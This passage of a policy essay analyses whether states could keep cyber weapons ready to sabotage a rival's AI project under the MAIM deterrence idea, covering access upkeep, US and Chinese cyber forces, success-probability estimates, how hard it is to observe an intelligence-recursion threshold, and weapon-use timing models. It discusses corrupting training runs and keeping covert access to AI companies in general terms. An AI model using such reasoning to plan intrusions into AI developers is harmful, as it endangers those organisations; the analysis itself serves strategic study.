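The other parts of the weapon need work too. At RAND's historical rate, a chain of four exploits needs one replaced about every 21 months, but if AI has made exploits fail ten times as fast, the chain needs nearly six replacements a year. The illustrative payload for corrupting a training run needed rewriting almost three times a year. After each of these changes, somebody has to test the whole weapon again. All this work only keeps the weapon as effective as it was against one target.

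A government can't easily stop maintaining its access as a gesture of goodwill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the US defence secretary reportedly ordered a one-day pause in offensive cyber operations against Russia in March 2025, and his department reportedly denied it. A pause that short would hardly matter. But if a state stopped all re-entries during three months of negotiations, it would lose about 40 per cent of its accesses at the 122-day median and would have to break in again if the talks failed.

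### What a cyber force needs

More than 40 states had publicly set up a military cyber command by 2022, but few seem able to do much with it. Smeets's *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), a summary of his book *No Shortcuts*, explains why. He divides what a force needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation.

He puts people first among the requirements, and many of them are not hackers. Lawyers vet the plans, and "targeteers" choose targets and estimate the damage to bystanders. Analysts who know the country try to predict how the victim's staff will react. Some operations also need an agent on site. In the Stuxnet operation, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic gathered information about the Iranian centrifuges.

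Cyber operators lose their skills if they don't use them. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets compares this to forgetting how to use a statistics program after graduate school. He says a unit that once carried out an impressive operation may not be able to repeat it ten years later, even if everyone stays. Some militaries thought six weeks would be enough to train an operator, while others have concluded that it takes at least a year.

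Smeets thinks exploits may matter least. He quotes Rob Joyce, who ran the hacking unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), as saying that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Healey estimated that in 2015 and 2016 the US government kept only dozens of new zero-days a year. Joyce's claim may not hold for an AI company that patches diligently.

Tools are hard to test before use. Smeets cites the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter, and how to cope with it, than to find a flaw to exploit.

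Attackers control an operation through servers and domain names, which they generally abandon after a failure. The hackers known as Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US election. Preparatory infrastructure lasts longer and can cost far more. It includes cyber ranges, which militaries use for training and testing, and databases of possible targets. Many European ranges cost a few million dollars, according to Smeets, while the US Army was investing a billion in one. A range that imitates a rival's data centre also needs updating when the data centre changes.

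Many cyber commands can't practise. Some are allowed to operate only in wartime or with a mandate from parliament, and can't even spy in peacetime, so they struggle to train and keep recruits. At the time of the interview, the Dutch cyber command had never deployed on its own, while Russian units have spent years learning in real networks.

Nakayama's (2023) review of the book *No shortcuts* names the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples of the few states that conduct cyber operations. A state may hold back for legal or diplomatic reasons, so inactivity is weak evidence of inability. But a state that has never tried to cause physical damage through a network has little basis for promising to do so.

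Smeets also distinguishes easy operations from hard ones. A thief who wants any handbag can smash the window of a parked car on a quiet evening. Stealing the bag from one particular car at 2 p.m., while somebody is driving it, takes far more preparation. Sabotage under MAIM is closer to the second theft because it targets a particular project, though the saboteur may have some choice about when to act.

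### The American force

American official figures are unusually detailed, but they combine attack, defence and the running of the military's own networks. The Department of Defense had no ready list of the organisations involved, so for *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) the congressional watchdog GAO questioned 134 organisations and found another 360. The budget figures below come from the *Overview* (2026) of the 2027 fiscal year request by the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) and from a breakdown by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

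| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Staff of all units conducting cyber operations, end of 2024 | 60,763, plus 9,501 contractors |
| Staff of units under Cyber Command or aligned with it | 14,542, plus 6,285 contractors |
| Teams in the Cyber Mission Force, 2022 | 133, with 14 more planned |
| Request for all cyber activities, 2027 | $20.5 billion |
| Part of that for cyber operations | $7.7 billion |
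| Part of the operations money for Cyber Command | $4.1 billion |

The Cyber Mission Force is Cyber Command's operational arm, the roughly 6,200 people whom Neslony described. Some of its teams protect American networks.

Cyber Command's spending looks more like the cost of running a service than of buying an arsenal. For 2025, Congress gave it $1.6 billion for operations and maintenance, $1.0 billion for research and development, and only about $110 million, or 4 per cent of the total, for procurement. The operations money also pays for defence and the headquarters, so it doesn't measure the cost of maintaining weapons, but little of the total goes to things that a state can buy once and store.

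General Joshua Rudd, who heads Cyber Command, told the Senate in April 2026 that his force met its readiness standards but was "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". He also admitted that when the department set up the command and its teams, it did not fully foresee what sustained operations would require (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*).

Sutton (2026), in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, says the Department of War had trouble recruiting people with the right skills, training them and keeping them from better-paid private jobs. In autumn 2025 the secretary of war approved a reform called CYBERCOM 2.0 to address this. It will create an organisation to manage talent, an advanced training centre and a centre for innovation. Sutton, the department's senior official for cyber policy, told Congress that she expected more from deepening people's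 skills and giving them more time at the keyboard than from adding staff. A congressman asked why the budget request didn't seem to support the reform more fully.

Cyber Command also wants AI to do some of the work. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) puts the request at $138 million, which implies about $5 million the year before. If AI agents could check accesses and adapt tools, a small team could maintain more weapons, but breaking in again would be no safer.

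There are no public figures for the cost of holding one target at risk or for the number of teams it takes. If all 147 teams now exist, dividing Cyber Command's $4.1 billion among them gives about $28 million a team, but that includes defensive work and leaves out the NSA's help. Even ten such teams would cost about $280 million a year, which a major power could easily pay to stop a project that it thought might end its independence. The people would be harder to spare than the money, since their skills are scarce and every other mission needs them. Rudd's list of those missions includes Venezuela, drug cartels, Iran and a possible crisis in the Pacific.

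### What outsiders know about China

Much less is public about China's force. Rudd calls it "substantial" and says Chinese defence, cybersecurity and technology companies support it, but gives no headcount or budget. China reorganised its armed forces in April 2024 and made its military hackers part of a new Cyberspace Force. Its civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, also runs hackers, partly through contractors.

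The best-known estimate of the number of Chinese hackers comes from Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, who told Congress in 2023 that they would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if those staff worked only on China. He was asking for money at the time, and the FBI is only a small part of the American effort, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many people China could assign to hacking an American AI project.

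China's behaviour is better evidence that it can do this kind of upkeep. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some networks for years, and Sutton says that it and another group, Salt Typhoon, have persisted even after being discovered. That doesn't show that either group could do the same inside a well-defended AI company.

### Constant contact instead of threats in reserve

American doctrine since 2018 has relied little on cyber weapons held in reserve. In a vision published that year, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, Cyber Command said it would operate continuously against adversaries, as close as possible to where their attacks originate, rather than wait to respond. It calls this persistent engagement.

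In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett start from the fact that computer networks keep states in constant contact with their adversaries, while new flaws keep appearing in everyone's systems. An adversary can therefore gain a great deal from many small intrusions, each too minor to justify carrying out a serious threat. Nuclear security depends on weapons that nobody fires, but they argue that a state becomes secure in cyberspace by keeping the initiative, which means closing its own flaws and exploiting the adversary's before the adversary can do the same.

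In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Harknett and Smeets define a campaign as a series of coordinated operations whose effects add up to a shift in power. One example is stealing parts of a missile defence design from several companies. They ask why a state would launch a highly destructive attack if it could gain an advantage less conspicuously, and suggest that a "slow-bleed" strategy is harder to notice than a "quick-stab" one.

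By this reasoning, MAIM depends on the wrong kind of capability, because a team that holds back a weapon for years gets no practice with it while the target keeps changing. A team that is constantly in its adversaries' networks stays skilled and would notice a new data centre sooner. But constant operations expose tools, and a saboteur can't practise on the target project without risking alarming it. The obvious compromise is to practise elsewhere, with tools that share nothing with those in reserve. That means maintaining two sets of tools, and the practice may not transfer well from, say, a drug cartel's network to an AI company's.

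Persistent engagement also threatens the tools and access that the other side holds in reserve. Cyber Command sends teams to search partner countries' networks for intruders, with the partners' consent. It ran more than two dozen of these missions in 2025, and they often end with the publication of malware samples. A Chinese saboteur who used the same tool against an American AI company and a ministry in a third country could lose access to both if an American team searched the ministry.

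Critics of persistent engagement doubt that constant contact makes anyone safer. Healey warned in 2019 that it could provoke adversaries into hitting back harder, whereas its supporters expected both sides to settle into tacit limits. Smeets has pointed out that American operations may pass through allies' networks, where they could disrupt the allies' own spying and damage trust. The results are also hard to judge. Eight years after the vision, Sutton describes China's intentions as "undeterred". Supporters of persistent engagement can take that as proof that threats don't work, but it doesn't show that persistent engagement works either.

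The theory also mainly explains competition below the level of armed attack, and Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett accept that threats of retaliation may still deter anything worse. Wrecking a data centre could well count as an armed attack. The theory is therefore a good reason to doubt that an unused cyber weapon will stay ready, but it doesn't refute MAIM's claim that the prospect of losing a whole AI project might deter a state.

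### Spying and sabotage through the same access

Spies and saboteurs get into a network in much the same way. Harknett and Smeets note that an operation to collect intelligence can turn into one that causes disruption. Using the same access for both saves effort, because an intruder who regularly copies documents also learns whether the access still works and what has changed inside the network. But it also creates a conflict, because sabotage tends to reveal the intruder, and the spies then lose their source.

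American military planners compare what an attack would achieve with the intelligence they would lose by carrying it out, which they call "intelligence gain/loss". Ash Carter, who was defence secretary during the campaign against the Islamic State group, complained in *A Lasting Defeat* (2017) that intelligence agencies tended to delay or try to block Cyber Command's useful operations, saying they would interfere with intelligence collection. Carter had a low opinion of the cyber operations against the group, but some generals thought they had worked very well.

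The conflict would be sharper over an AI project. A state relies on its spies to learn that the rival has crossed the threshold, and their information becomes more valuable as the project nears it. After a strike, the state would need them even more, to find out how much delay it had caused and whether the project had resumed. If it sabotages the project through its only access, it may then have no way to find out. Adding two separate accesses for spying to the three for sabotage would raise the upkeep from about six re-entries a year to ten.

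Agencies that are good at spying may also be less prepared for sabotage. Lawfare's review of *No Shortcuts* observes that states are very well organised for some tasks, such as espionage, but may lag in working out how to use offensive capabilities for national objectives. An agency that judges its success by the documents it collects has little reason to commit its best access to a weapon it may never use.

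In the United States, one person can settle much of this, because the head of Cyber Command also runs the NSA. Rudd says that holding both jobs lets him make decisions "at the speed of war". A 2022 study for the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence similarly found that separate leaders would make protecting the country more costly and less decisive. Smeets also treats close integration of military and intelligence hackers as a sign of a capable force, and gives Britain's National Cyber Force as an example. But if the person in charge of both values spying too highly, or too little, nobody of equal rank can argue for the other use.

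Until 2018, an operation like Stuxnet needed the US president's approval. That year, a classified directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, let the defence secretary approve certain operations for particular missions. But the president would almost certainly still want to decide whether to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's most important AI project. China has published nothing comparable about who would make that decision, or whose spies would have to give up their access.

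## The odds that the capability works on the day

A state's cyber weapon will work when a rival's AI project crosses the threshold only if the state still has access, the payload still fits the target and the damage causes enough delay. Under the assumptions below, a state that maintains three separate accesses has about a 49 per cent chance of success. If one alarm can lead the rival to close all three, the chance falls to about 28 per cent. The state must also notice in time that the rival has crossed the threshold, and in 2026 even insiders found it hard to say how close one leading company was to it.

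### Readiness

Readiness is the share of time during which a state could use a capability immediately. If an access stays usable for an average of *U* days and then takes an average of *R* days to rebuild, its readiness is *U*/(*U* + *R*). The same formula applies to exploits that a state keeps replacing. For comparison, a lift that runs for 90 days between breakdowns and takes ten days to repair is available 90 per cent of the time.

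Mandiant's figures for espionage intrusions imply that spies keep access to a network for an average of 176 days. There seem to be no published figures for how long they take to regain access after being caught, so the calculation assumes 180 days. That is roughly in line with Sandworm's first attack on Ukraine's grid, in which the hackers found a flaw in the control software five months after sending their first emails. Readiness, the share of time the attacker has access, is then 176/356, or about 49 per cent.

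The earlier estimate of six re-entries a year assumed that the state replaces a lost access immediately. If each replacement takes 180 days, a state trying to maintain three accesses loses only about three a year, because about half are missing at any time.

### From one access to a working weapon

Spare accesses help a great deal if they fail independently. Each of the three has about a 51 per cent chance of being unusable on a given day, so there is about a 13 per cent chance that all three are unusable and about an 87 per cent chance that at least one works.

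The payload also has to fit its target, and the calculation assumes a 0.8 chance that it does. That chance is hard to maintain when the target's software changes quickly. In the earlier illustration of a payload for corrupting a training run, the chance that it still works falls to 0.8 only 29 days after the last update. For a payload aimed at the cooling system, the same drop takes nearly four months.

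The last assumption is a 0.7 chance that the damage delays the project enough. That is generous if the state needs enough time to overtake a rival that leads by several months. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. It expects that AI developers would notice an attack on their chips and stop it before it reached most of the chips, by turning off the power if necessary. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. The assumption is easier to defend if the state needs only a few weeks to prepare a heavier attack.

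Multiplying the three chances gives 0.87 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 49 per cent. This equals the readiness of a single access only by coincidence.

The multiplication is valid only if each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Delaney uses the same method in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* to estimate the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow American AI development by at least six months. He puts the chance that China expects a US superintelligence to disempower it at 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it attacks effectively, and if it does attack effectively, a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. The product is about 25 per cent. In the cyber weapon calculation, 0.8 likewise has to be the chance that the payload fits given that the state still has access. That chance might be higher than it would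 be without access, because an intruder who is still inside can see what has changed.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. All of the alternative values are assumptions.

| Input | Starting value | Worse value | Chance of success | Better value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean life of an access | 176 days | 88 days | 39% | 352 days | 54% |
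| Mean time to rebuild it | 180 days | 360 days | 39% | 90 days | 54% |
| Independent accesses | 3 | 1 | 28% | 6 | 55% |
| Payload still fits | 0.8 | 0.4 | 24% | 1.0 | 61% |
| Effect is sufficient | 0.7 | 0.35 | 24% | 1.0 | 70% |

The payload and its effect matter most. Halving the probability of either halves the chance of success, whereas halving the life of an access lowers it by only ten percentage points, because the state has two spare accesses. Even with unlimited accesses, the payload and its effect would limit the chance of success to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent.

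A state that has three good accesses should therefore next study the target and find a way to cause longer delays. A state with only one should probably start by getting a second, which would raise its chance of success from 28 to 42 per cent.

### When one alarm removes every access

Three accesses to the same project are unlikely to fail independently. If they share a tool, its discovery can expose all three. A company-wide password reset can close them, and if they all depend on the same remote-login software, one update to it would too.

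If all three accesses always fail and recover together, they are no better than one, and adding more of the same kind doesn't help. The chance that at least one works drops from 87 to 49 per cent, and the chance of success drops to 0.49 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 28 per cent.

The true chance is probably between these extremes. If a planner thinks it equally likely that the accesses are fully independent and that they all fail together, the chance of success is about 38 per cent. To raise that chance, the state would have to use different tools, enter through different suppliers and assign separate teams, which would make upkeep more expensive.

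Timing creates another common failure. Readiness is an average over time, so it gives the odds on the day only if that day is typical. But AI companies may tighten their security just before the threshold. If this halves the mean life of an access to 88 days, doubles the rebuilding time to 360 days, and lasts long enough for the averages to settle, the chance of success is 27 per cent with independent accesses and 11 per cent if they fail together. These figures still assume that the payload fits as well as before, which is less likely during a security overhaul.

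### Lead time and warning time

A state that has no usable access when the rival crosses the threshold may still have time to regain it. Warning time is the period between learning that the rival has crossed and the last moment at which a strike would still help. If the lead time for regaining access is longer than the warning time, the state must have the weapon ready beforehand.

Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that a recursion would take months to years, which would allow much more warning than the days to weeks they attribute to Abecassis. In his own essay for MIRI, Abecassis gives no number and says only that others find it plausible that a recursion could happen too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice, but an unexpected jump in capabilities might not.

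A state with no weapon at that point would probably be too late to build one, but a state that has already built one may only need to regain access. The table assumes that such a state has the same chance of regaining access every day, takes 180 days on average, and strikes as soon as it has one working access. The payload and the effect keep their starting values.

| Warning time | Accesses fail independently | Accesses fail together |
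|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 28% |
| Two weeks | 50% | 30% |
| Three months | 54% | 39% |
| One year | 56% | 52% |

Two weeks of warning makes almost no difference, but a year makes a large difference if the accesses fail together, because a year is usually long enough for the state to recover from losing them all. So the speed of the recursion matters most to a state whose accesses share a weakness.

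Warning time is also shorter than the recursion. A state would have about two weeks left to act in a three-month recursion if its spies needed six weeks to recognise it and its leaders took another five to decide what to do.

### How fast research is being automated

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on how much AI speeds up the building of AI. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

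The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord also disputes part of what remains, arguing that the jump in test scores partly reflects one unusually large training run and that without it progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but outsiders can't check the main reasons because they are in the redacted material.

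Hendrycks and Khoja's definition of an intelligence recursion requires fully autonomous research, so a doubling of the pace does not by itself qualify. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), human researchers still control the process and mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

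OpenAI's figures suggest the same. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at monitoring training runs 79 per cent of the time, but at launching them only 35 per cent. OpenAI was measuring its own products, and by its figures people still have a lot of the work to do.

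Nobody knows how long the remaining steps will take. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration within a year and could not rule out much faster progress within six months. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, is more cautious. It says that progress could slow down as well as speed up, and that people still set research priorities and judge the results.

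If Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right, a state that began its first weapon in November 2026 and took a year to build it would finish after the threshold. But none of this evidence settles the disagreement between Abecassis and his critics, because it concerns the approach to a recursion, not how fast a recursion would go once it started. The gradual approach so far is a reason to expect some months of visible change before a recursion starts, if the state is looking in the right place.

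### Whether a rival would see the crossing

Anthropic's own threshold is the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026 it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR analysed the company's private numbers and got a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

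The November documents were even harder to interpret. On the 9th, Anthropic said it did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. On the 10th, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. A foreign intelligence agency reading them would still have to decide whether its rival had crossed a threshold, and MAIM's threshold is no easier to measure.

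The models behind the speed-up are also secret. METR's analysis included three that Anthropic had finished between July and October but not released, so a rival judging only by public products would have been months behind. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders find it hard to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

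The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised this problem before any of these reports appeared, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that states can count chips and data centres but may miss better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing power than they expected. He adds that progress may come in spurts, that many laboratories at many sites are hard to watch, and that spying on them could itself cause a crisis. A state could also spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is.

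Better inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to allow them. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat needs a threshold that outsiders can monitor, and they may be unable to monitor it until the threat has persuaded states to allow inspections. MIRI also warns that a state could approach the threshold in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

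Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier threshold. This would give the saboteur more warning, but the project would look more like ordinary AI research at that stage and be harder to identify.

Arnold may be too pessimistic about what China can learn about American projects. American companies now publish measurements of their own automation, and one let outsiders in to check. Chinese developers seem to have published nothing comparable, although Arnold notes that the models they release openly reveal something. An American saboteur would therefore probably have a harder task than a Chinese one.

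Assuming a state has a 70 per cent chance of recognising the crossing in time, its overall chance of success falls from 49 to 34 per cent if its accesses fail independently, and from 28 to 19 per cent if they fail together.

A false alarm is harmful too. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. A state that struck in response would risk retaliation and use up a weapon it might need for a real recursion later.

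### Why confidence is hard to earn

A state can improve its estimate of each part by testing, but it can't safely test the whole weapon on the target. A full test would do the damage that the state only means to threaten. Even a partial test can reveal the weapon, as apparently happened to Triton's makers.

Nuclear weapons were much easier to test. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Each test destroyed a warhead but provided some evidence about the others of the same design. US weapons laboratories now take apart sample warheads every year, inspect the parts and use simulations to judge how ageing affects them. The laboratory directors then report on whether each type is still safe and reliable.

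Repeated tests are necessary because one success proves very little. If a weapon works with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p* raised to the power *n*. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that a weapon works at least 90 per cent of the time needs 29 successes in a row, since 0.9 to the power 29 is just under 0.05. After one successful test, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the weapon works at least 5 per cent of the time.

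A state could easily run 29 tests on a replica of the rival's data centre, but they would all share the replica's mistakes. If the state's spies recorded the wrong version of a program, the weapon could pass every test and then fail on the target. A replica also goes out of date. By the earlier illustration, there is about an even chance that within three months the target will change in a way that defeats a payload for corrupting training, and building the replica may take longer than that. Testing on the state's own AI clusters would be cheaper, but the rival may have set up the same chips quite differently.

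A state could partly test its capability by starting low on the escalation ladder, with a small disruption. It would learn whether its access worked, whether the payload fitted the target and how quickly the rival's staff recovered. But the rival would learn from the disruption too, and might find the accesses that the state was saving for a heavier strike.

When the state makes the threat, it can only forecast a 49 per cent chance of success. On the day, it can check its accesses. If at least one works, the chance rises to 56 per cent, and if none does, it is zero until the state gets back in. But a working login doesn't prove that the access is safe, because the rival may be watching it, as the FBI did in Littleton.

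## When to use a weapon that is losing its value

A cyber weapon that works today may not work next year, so a state must choose between using it now and saving it for something more important. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev show in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) that waiting is better if the weapon is likely to keep working while unused, if using it would reveal it, and if the stakes are occasionally far higher than usual. A weapon against an AI project probably meets the last two conditions but not the first.

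### The model

Axelrod and Iliev adapted a model of surprise that Axelrod, a political scientist, had published in 1979. They compare a cyber weapon to a double agent. If an agency saves its double agent for a big occasion, the enemy may discover him before then.

In the model, time passes in periods, such as years. At the start of each one, the holder learns how much it would gain by using the weapon now. It doesn't know what it could gain in later years, but it knows how likely each amount is. It therefore picks a cut-off and uses the weapon whenever the possible gain is at least that high. The symbols are:

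- *s*, the **stakes**: what the current situation makes the weapon worth.
- *T*, the **stakes cut-off**: the lowest stakes at which the holder uses the weapon.
- Pr(*s* ≥ *T*): the probability that the stakes reach the cut-off in a given period.
- *G*(*T*): the average gain in the periods when the holder uses the weapon.
- *P*, **persistence**: the probability that an unused weapon still works one period later.
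- *S*, **stealth**: the probability that a weapon still works one period after the holder uses it.
- *w*, the **discount factor**: what a gain of 1 next period is worth today.
- *V*, the **value** of having a working weapon, counting all its possible future uses.

If the stakes reach the cut-off, the holder gets *G*(*T*) now and has a chance *S* of keeping the weapon, which is worth *wSV*. If they don't, it gets nothing now and has a chance *P* of keeping the weapon, which is worth *wPV*. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

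*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

Collecting the terms with *V* on one side and dividing gives:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)]

The best cut-off is the one that makes *V* largest. Using the weapon lowers its chance of surviving from *P* to *S*, which reduces its future value to the holder by *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. The best cut-off equals this loss, so the holder should use the weapon whenever the stakes are higher.

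### Rolling a die for the stakes

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with an example in which the roll of a fair die sets each year's stakes. The discount factor is 0.9, and using the weapon halves its chance of surviving the year, so *S* = *P*/2.

Suppose persistence is 0.9 and the cut-off is 3. The stakes reach 3 in two years out of three, and the average gain in those years is 4.5, so the top of the fraction is 2/3 × 4.5, or 3. The bottom is (1 − 0.81) + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.45, or 0.46. The weapon is worth 3/0.46, or about 6.5.

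They also suggest replacing the stakes with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the most important events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones. They don't publish results for this version, but we can calculate them with the same equation. The table shows the weapon's value under each policy, with the best policy in each column in bold.

| Use the weapon on a roll of | Stakes 1 to 6, *P* = 0.9 | Stakes 1 to 6, *P* = 0.3 | Stakes 1 to 32, *P* = 0.9 | Stakes 1 to 32, *P* = 0.3 |
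|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 5.88 | **4.05** | 17.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 or more | 6.32 | 3.96 | 19.6 | **12.3** |
| 3 or more | **6.52** | 3.66 | 21.7 | 12.2 |
| 4 or more | 6.37 | 3.13 | 23.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 or more | 5.64 | 2.37 | **24.6** | 10.3 |
| 6 | 3.88 | 1.33 | 20.7 | 7.1 |

With the ordinary die, the best cut-off falls from 3 to 1 when persistence drops from 0.9 to 0.3, so the holder of a short-lived weapon should use it at the first opportunity, however low the stakes. With the doubling stakes, the cut-off falls from 16 (a roll of 5) to 2. If the stakes never change, as for a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, the holder gains nothing by waiting at any level of persistence.

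### A weapon kept for one event

Under MAIM, a state is supposed to keep its weapon until a rival crosses the threshold. In the die example, that means using it only on a six. With the doubling stakes, this policy is worth 16 per cent less than the best one if persistence is 0.9, and 42 per cent less if it is 0.3. The holder passes up good opportunities while it waits, and it often loses the weapon before a six comes up.

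An intelligence recursion would be rarer than a six and could matter much more. Suppose the crossing has a chance *q* of coming each year, an ordinary use of the weapon in any other year is worth 1, and any use destroys the weapon. The state should save the weapon if stopping the recursion is worth more than [1 − *wP*(1 − *q*)]/(*qwP*) ordinary uses. The chance that the weapon still works when the crossing comes is *q*/[1 − *P*(1 − *q*)]. The table assumes that *q* is 10 per cent and *w* is again 0.9.

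| Persistence over a year | Ordinary uses the event must be worth | Chance the weapon still works on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (assumed) | 3.3 | 53% |
| 0.56 (four exploits at RAND's death rate) | 11 | 20% |
| 0.18 (the same four at three times that rate) | 53 | 12% |

A state that thinks its independence is at risk would probably value stopping a recursion far more than 53 times as much as one piece of ordinary espionage. It should therefore save even the worst of these weapons, although that weapon will probably be useless when it is needed. Most of the 12 per cent comes from the chance that the crossing happens in the first year. Upkeep improves these odds by raising the weapon's persistence.

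### Noisy weapons and short-lived weapons

Greater stealth lowers the best cut-off, which is the opposite of the effect of persistence. A holder who expects to keep the weapon after using it has little reason to wait for higher stakes. In Axelrod and Iliev's ordinary die example, with persistence held at 0.8, the best cut-off is 3 if stealth is 0.1, but only 1 if stealth is 0.7 or more.

Axelrod and Iliev's clearest example of bad timing is China's halt to rare earth exports in 2010. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. Electronics makers need rare earths, and China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China could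 have kept this leverage for years by not using it, but used it up in a minor dispute.

They also thought China had lost the ability to restrict rare-earth exports again. But China did so in 2025, during its trade dispute with the United States, so the capability seems to have survived its first use better than they expected.

Sabotage of an AI project has low stealth and low persistence. Stopping a training run would alert the staff, which is a reason to wait until the stakes are high. But the attacker also has a reason to strike early, because the project keeps changing its software and closing off access.

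Low persistence has the stronger effect in the doubling-stakes example. When stealth is zero, meaning that any use destroys the weapon, the best cut-off is still 16 if persistence is 0.9. It falls to 4 if persistence is 0.3, because the holder loses little by using a weapon that would probably stop working even if it weren't used.

Holders also have reason to use a weapon early when other people are searching for the same flaw. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that a growing market for zero-days would lower persistence, because more people would be searching, and that holders would use their weapons sooner. AI bug-finding should have the same effect. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that an attacker may worry that another attacker will use the flaw first and so expose it.

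If a state can replace what it loses so quickly that it is just as likely to have a working weapon next year whether or not it strikes now, then *P* equals *S*. Striking now doesn't reduce what the state can do later, so it should use the weapon at every opportunity. AI may bring states closer to replacing exploits this quickly. It is less likely to do so for access, since a project that has just been attacked will be looking for intruders.

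### Does a cyber weapon work only once?

Hall (2017), in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that a cyber weapon can work more than once. The attacker can strike again with it until the defender has detected the attack, found the flaw and installed a fix. A weapon's stealth would be zero only if it always stopped working after one use.

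Each step can be slow. A 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, which Hall summarises, used data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months and averaged 312 days. Axelrod and Iliev suggest this average as a benchmark for stealth. If defenders discover attacks at a constant rate, the average implies a stealth of about 0.31 over a year.

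Making and installing the fix takes more time. Hall and Rowe describe a Microsoft flaw that a researcher reported privately in October 2016. Attacks began in January 2017, but Microsoft released no patch until 11 April, partly because it wanted to fix similar flaws at the same time. Owners can take even longer to install a patch. Two months after the patch for Heartbleed, only half of the 600,000 websites at risk had installed it, and almost three years after it, a search found about 200,000 vulnerable devices.

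Much of this delay would disappear at an AI company under attack. Its staff would notice a ruined training run much sooner than a quiet theft of documents. They could use their own models to look for the flaw, and they could disconnect the affected machines without waiting for a patch. Hall and Rowe themselves expect tailored weapons with dramatic effects to lose their usefulness quickly, because such attacks attract publicity and a thorough investigation. The weapon might still work against another organisation that hasn't heard about the attack, but that doesn't help a state that needs to stop a particular project.

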